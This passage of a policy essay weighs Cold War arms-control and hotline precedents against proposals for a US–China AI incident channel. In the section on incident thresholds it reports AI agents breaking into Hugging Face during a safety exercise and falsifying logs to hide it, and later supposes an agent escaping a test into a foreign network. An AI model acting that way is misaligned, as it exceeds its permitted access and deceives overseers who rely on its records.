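The skeptics' case is strong if survival means that an agreement is still in force. Every treaty limiting US and Russian missiles has ended, whereas most of the less demanding Cold War measures remain at least formally in place. Their case is much weaker if an agreement only had to last through the crises of the Cold War. The ABM Treaty lasted through all the crises that followed it, and the SALT II limits held in practice through most of the worst years. The crises stopped a ratification, several negotiations, trade and exchanges, but they did not end any of the arms limits in the table that the two governments were already observing.

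Other codings are also disputable. The ABM Treaty seems to have required little sacrifice if one considers only 1972. One could count the INF Treaty as thirty years of success, or as perhaps twenty followed by cheating.

The table's seventeen rows are too few to give a reliable survival rate, and they are not independent. Most involve the same two governments, and the fate of one agreement often affected another, as when Washington used START as leverage over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Reclassifying two or three disputed cases could erase any difference in survival between cheap and costly agreements. The table also contains only cases that somebody thought worth recording. Cheap proposals that officials dropped after a single meeting are probably the most underrepresented.

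### Crises that never happened

Survivorship bias makes agreements look more successful than they were, but another kind of missing evidence makes them look less successful. When an agreement prevents a crisis, historians have no crisis to study. Suppose ten dangerous encounters would each have become a crisis, and a set of naval rules stops eight of them. A historian who studies only the two remaining crises sees that the rules failed both times and concludes that they never work. Collier and Mahoney draw some of their examples of selection problems from research on international deterrence, where this problem is severe because a successful threat may leave no visible confrontation.

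This problem affects the hotline less than the naval rules, since leaders normally use the hotline only after a crisis has begun. There may be no record of a collision that two captains avoided by following the rules, or of a missile test that alarmed nobody because the other side had announced it.

However, defenders can't claim these invisible successes just because no incident occurred. They need evidence that the measure changed behavior, such as the particular Soviet and American maneuvers that stopped after complaints at the naval reviews, or a comparison with similar encounters where no rules applied. For most of the measures in the table, nobody has made such a comparison.

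### The absence of nuclear war

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, and it is tempting to give the agreements between them some of the credit. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that the measures helped or that they made no difference. If they helped, the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war was 90 percent, and if they did not, it was 60 percent. After learning that there was no war, this person should raise the probability that the measures helped from 50 percent to

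0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

That is a modest change, even with generous numbers. Fear of retaliation, caution and luck could also have kept the peace, and the evidence doesn't separate their effects from the hotline's.

Survivorship bias also applies here in its most literal form, because nobody would be writing about the lessons of Cold War agreements after a full nuclear war. Anyone who asks whether the measures worked will find that no such war has happened, whether or not the measures were useful. On one view, the absence of such a war therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind, and the probability in the example should stay at 50 percent.

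That conclusion may go too far. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, even though he would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him. A smaller nuclear war would have left plenty of historians, so its absence is ordinary evidence, though not very strong. Records of near misses are more informative, because people lived to describe them. The hotline messages about the USS *Liberty* are better evidence about the value of the measures than the peaceful outcome of the Cold War.

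## Cold War precedents in the case for US–China AI cooperation

Advocates of US–China cooperation on AI rely on only a few of these cases. Some cite the hotline, others cite Cold War sharing of nuclear safety technology, and others start from Washington's record with Beijing. Their arguments differ in strength partly because only some advocates count the failures.

### Which cases the proposals use

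In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Lawfare, 2024), Ruhl relies mainly on the hotline and the Accidents Agreement. He proposes either a dedicated line for AI incidents or an explicit agreement to discuss them on existing lines. He imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell the Chinese quickly that the drone's actions were unintended.

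Ruhl admits that the evidence for hotlines is weak, because most crisis messages are classified and nobody can know how the crises would have gone without the line. He also acknowledges that Beijing has ignored its existing hotlines. But he leaves out October 1973, when neither leader used the hotline on the worst days, and he lists the invasion of Afghanistan among the crises that leaders used it to calm, although President Carter described his message as the toughest of his presidency. These facts would lower a reader's estimate of how much an AI hotline would help. They would not much weaken his conclusion that the two governments should set one up, since he claims only that it could help.

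He also mentions one call that succeeded, in contrast to the unanswered ones. In 2020, American defense officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the defense telephone link to reassure his counterpart, allegedly saying, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." China was worried and so had a reason to take the call, which fits the view that a channel works when both governments want to talk.

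In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) use a Cold War precedent in which American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They infer that rivals can share some safety knowledge and withhold the rest. For example, Washington and Beijing could discuss how to organize tests for dangerous capabilities without revealing the specific tricks that make a model misbehave. Knight and Singer do not cite the hotline or the naval rules.

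RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares the Soviet case with other cases of sharing nuclear safety technology, including permissive action links, which lock a weapon until someone enters a code. It finds that earlier contacts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate, and that a lack of them impeded US cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favored sharing. Knight and Singer are writing about China, so their readers most need the Chinese case. Including it would make early success look less likely, but it would also add a reason to start talks now, if RAND is right that earlier contact makes the difference.

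*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, does not mention any Cold War agreement. They cite Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a 2015 cybersecurity deal, which they say Beijing kept poorly. Since they include a failure and claim only that talks could "at best" keep AI from causing or worsening a crisis, their conclusion doesn't depend on a favorable choice of cases. The naval rules would even have helped their argument, because one of their examples is a collision between two countries' autonomous drone ships.

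Two proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Godek and Elmgren model theirs on the US–China maritime talks. They propose a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, routinely share information, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. They present the talks as proof that such a dialogue can last, but their summary of the case does not mention that China canceled the talks in 2022. The omission matters mainly for incident reporting, since the talks were never a way to reach Beijing in an emergency.

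The institute's other proposal, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, addresses the failures directly. It lists the calls that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 and the silence of the defense telephone link in 2022 and 2023. It adds that officials must request a call on that link 48 hours ahead, which would make the link useless while an AI system was attacking a power grid. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel that is based in civilian agencies, has technical staff and is used regularly between emergencies. One of their models is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the State Department already runs.

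They choose civilian agencies because they think military contacts are more likely to be disrupted by politics. Recent Chinese behavior supports this, but the Cold War record doesn't. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland, Washington cut civilian exchanges, but the US and Soviet navies kept meeting. The Soviet Navy protected those meetings because it valued them. A channel's survival may depend more on whether the agency running it wants to keep it than on whether that agency is military or civilian. The CNAS analysts consider military AI the most tractable subject for the two governments to discuss.

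### The channel agreed in September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Knight and Singer think the meeting failed because the US sent technical experts while China sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the two governments then held no official talks on AI for more than two years.

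Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. Days later the leaders met in Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed.

The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. It also said the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) has the same two commitments but uses the term "AI". Trump prefers "super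 intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

Neither statement defines an incident, specifies what a government should report or gives a date for opening the channel, and these omissions matter more than the difference in names. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also included deliberate attacks that use AI, whereas Elmgren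 and Koh would use other channels to discuss attacks clearly attributable to a government.

In one real case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Both companies were American, so Triolo's trigger would apply only if the agents had also entered Chinese systems, or if "either country" covered purely domestic break-ins. Because the logs were falsified, an American official might also have to reassure Beijing about agents whose actions their own developer had not yet reconstructed.

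On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

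Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report does not mention a separate meeting of the AI dialogue. It remains unclear whether officials held the round that both governments had promised, or whether the incident channel has opened.

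### Is the channel cheap?

The AI channel would cost little, since each government would need only a secure connection and some staff available at all hours. Elmgren and Koh call a voluntary channel "among the lowest-cost instruments" either government has for managing AI risks. It would not restrict what either country builds or how its armed forces operate.

Reporting an AI incident could reveal much more secret information. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its agents has escaped a test and entered a foreign network. Reporting the incident would show Beijing that the agent can escape, and it may reveal which safeguards failed or how the agent got in. A Chinese laboratory could learn what American models can now do, and an intelligence service could learn where the company's defenses are weak. A government can leave out some of these details, but if it leaves out all of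 them, the other side may not believe the intrusion was an accident.

A missile launch notice reveals far less than a report of an AI failure would. Elmgren and Koh describe the AI channel more accurately when they refer to malfunctions and loss of control, because its closest Cold War precedent is then the duty in the Accidents Agreement to report a false warning. No confirmed accident report under that agreement is publicly known, so its half-century in force is not evidence that governments will admit failures their rivals might never have noticed.

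A simple inequality shows which AI incidents governments would have reason to report. Let p be the chance that the other side notices the incident and mistakes it for an attack, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of what a report reveals. If a report removes the danger of a mistake, reporting pays when

p × L > c.

Suppose L is 100 units and c is 10. If an escaped agent has reached Chinese networks, p might be 0.3, so the expected loss from silence is 30 and the government should report. If the company stopped the agent inside its own systems, p might be 0.01. The expected loss from silence is then only 1, and the government has a reason to say nothing.

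The numbers are invented, but the difference is probably real. Such a channel would be most useful for explaining incidents that cross borders, and governments would also have the most reason to use it then. They would be less likely to report near misses they had contained, even though the other side might learn a great deal from them.

During the Cold War, the government that sent a notice also owned the missile or ship it concerned. But AI companies own most of the systems that might cause an incident, so officials can report only what the companies tell them. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills have stalled in Congress. The AI safety accord between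 companies and the White House doesn't require the companies to report to regulators either. A new federal task force is developing ways for companies to report incidents, but it has no power to enforce them.

The American government also has limited means of checking what it hears. Lee and Hedlin write that the Commerce Department's AI testing center has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models last year, compared with one from British developers.

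China's government has more authority over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin find gaps there too. Several agencies split oversight of AI, some lack technical expertise, and many of the best-qualified people work in research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where most of the people who understand AI risks work outside the governments responsible for handling crises.

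In 1995 Norway's warning about its research rocket failed to get from one part of the Russian government to another. A warning about AI would have to pass from an American company to an American agency, then to a Chinese agency, and finally to someone in China who could understand it. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but would start building a channel between the governments anyway, because they fear good domestic systems would take too long to develop. Starting early is reasonable if officials use the channel to reach the right person and don't assume that person will know what happened.

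Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. This supports the defenders' explanation more than the skeptics', because a channel that is inexpensive to run can still fail if one government worries about what it reveals each time it uses it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was more cautious, suggesting that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

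The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described carries its own risk. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls technical discussions of dangerous-capability tests "delicate but doable", because working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. In its example, a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary, but those percentages are hard to estimate beforehand. RAND also warns that much AI safety technology has other uses, which makes it less suitable for sharing than a lock on a nuclear weapon.

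### New chip controls and a summit in the same week

The AI talks quickly faced a small test. On November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Three days later, Trump and Xi met as planned and, according to Bessent, reached their agreement on human involvement in military decisions.

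Chinese experts had warned against this kind of timing. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Sun Chenghao, another scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Knight and Singer also wanted to keep AI talks separate from the ups and downs of the wider relationship. The September session was not separate, because it was held within the trade consultations. Yet Beijing didn't respond to the chip controls by refusing to discuss AI.

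This gives a defender only limited evidence that AI talks can survive rivalry over AI itself, because both leaders had strong reasons to keep the peace that week. Their governments had extended a trade truce and were negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. China was hosting the regional summit where they met, and another meeting was due in December. Canceling the AI discussion would have endangered other things Beijing wanted. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the chip controls and the unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations, so the reaction may not be over.

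A calculation shows how little one such episode reveals. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the AI dialogue is robust or fragile. During a thaw, new chip controls might leave a robust dialogue standing 95 percent of the time and a fragile one standing 80 percent of the time. After seeing it survive, this person should raise the probability that it is robust from 50 percent to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54 percent.

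In a crisis over Taiwan, the corresponding chances might be 60 percent and 10 percent. Survival would then raise the probability to 86 percent. The Cold War naval rules faced a test closer to this one in 1980, when Washington was looking for ways to punish Moscow but still sent its delegation. The US–China AI dialogue has not yet faced a comparable test.

### Notices, encounters and limits

The Cold War cases support some kinds of AI agreement much better than others. The table matches the main proposals with their nearest precedents.

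| Proposed AI measure | Nearest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Named contact points with regular traffic | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Companies hold much of the information |
| Notices of AI accidents | Accidents Agreement of 1971 | Incidents may be more frequent, and software is harder to explain |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous ships or aircraft | Naval rules of 1972 | China objects to many of the American patrols |
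| Notices of large training runs | Launch notices of 1988 | The other side may be unable to see the event |
| A promise to keep humans in command | Promises of restraint, 1972 and 1973 | The promise is narrower, but violations may be hidden |
| Limits on training or deployment | SALT, INF and START | Inspectors would have to examine computing, not missiles |

The precedents are most useful for contact points and for rules about encounters. Ruhl reports that the US National Security Commission on AI proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 naval agreement, and that a study by the Center for a New American Security developed the idea. Ruhl manages the fund that paid for that study. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has also pointed to the success of the 1972 agreement. The record gives reason to expect that two armed forces can list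 dangerous maneuvers and complain about them privately, but it does not show that a list would make China accept American patrols off its coast.

Autonomous vessels might make some rules easier to follow. A navy could program them to keep a fixed distance and could change the behavior of a whole fleet after a complaint. But a rival watching a drone ship swerve might not be able to tell whether it had malfunctioned or followed an order. The annual naval reviews worked partly because officers could ask what a captain had been thinking, which they can't do with a drone ship.

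Ruhl's proposal for notices of major training runs goes further than his precedent, the missile launch notices of the 1971 agreement. The timing and size of a training run can reveal a company's plans, and because runs take place inside data centers, the other side may find it hard to check whether the notices are complete. In 2024 Ruhl could point to an executive order that required American companies to give the US government similar information. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so Washington would now have to restore some form of domestic reporting before it could promise Beijing complete notices.

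The agreement in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions resembles the Cold War promises of restraint. Bessent said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", but he didn't explain what counts as major or how either side would know that the other was complying. Such a promise may reflect what both armed forces already intend to do. It would become hard to keep only if one of them came to believe that waiting for a human decision would lose a battle, and the promises of 1972 and 1973 are a discouraging precedent for that situation.

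Limits on training or deploying AI systems would require each country to give up capabilities it might want, so they are more like limits on missiles than like the hotline. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* gives two reasons to expect even more difficulty with AI. Governments can count missiles and warheads, but they can't easily count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do. And the same model that advances scientific research can help someone cause great harm, so separating civilian from military uses is harder than with nuclear technology.

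The disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile suggest how an AI agreement might go wrong. Each side could see the other's large data centers, as the United States could see the radar, but would have to infer what the chips were computing, much as it had to infer the missile's range. A violation would also be harder to undo than the radar, which Moscow could dismantle, because a company that has trained a forbidden model can keep copies of it.

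Either government could also be strongly tempted to break a limit, since both countries see AI as a strategic advantage. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A large training run takes weeks or months, but a government that had promised not to deploy a finished model could do so in a day. A deployment limit would therefore be especially vulnerable in a crisis, like a limit on missiles that a government keeps in storage.

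Limits on AI need not fail, since the INF Treaty and New START both worked for years. Those treaties are better evidence about such limits than the hotline's long life. But advocates who cite them as precedents also have to accept that the INF Treaty required intrusive inspections, that both treaties depended on shared interests in predictability, and that both eventually collapsed when one side preferred to be free of them.

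### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Defenders of modest AI measures have a good reply to the complaint that such measures achieve little. They say contact points and notices build habits, working relationships and technical knowledge that make more demanding agreements possible later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking". Xiao would begin with emergency contact points between agencies and let them develop into more formal crisis channels. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation.

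RAND's comparison of nuclear safety sharing is the most direct evidence for this. If its finding about earlier contact also holds for AI, talking now may have benefits that won't appear until the two governments need to share something important. But the comparison covers very few countries, and governments that are able to talk at all are probably better placed to cooperate later, whether or not the talking helped.

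The history of the US–Soviet measures also offers some support, since the two governments upgraded the hotline and gave their risk reduction centers new subjects to handle. People who already operated a working link could extend it more easily than they could have built a new one. But these steps mostly led to further measures of the same kind, so they are much better evidence that a message service can grow than that it can turn into a limit on weapons.

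In two important cases, the larger negotiation came first. The working group that drafted the Accidents Agreement was part of the SALT talks, and the 1988 launch notices came out of a draft START treaty. Negotiators trying to limit weapons produced these modest measures along the way, which is nearly the reverse of what the defenders describe. Where a modest measure did come first, shared fear can explain what followed. The hotline and the ban on above-ground nuclear tests both came in the summer after the Cuban missile crisis, so it would be rash to conclude that one led to the other.

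The US–China record is not much more encouraging. Sixteen years passed between the maritime talks of 1998 and a memorandum on safe encounters. By 2022, officials knew the subject and one another better, but Chinese leaders still stopped talking after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

For AI, the best example so far is the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement appears to have extended that commitment to other major military actions. The first promise seems to have made room for the broader one, though a change of president and a thaw in trade relations came between them. The broader one is still only a promise, with no public procedure for carrying it out. The Geneva meeting of May 2024 was also a small step, and no official talks followed for more than two years.
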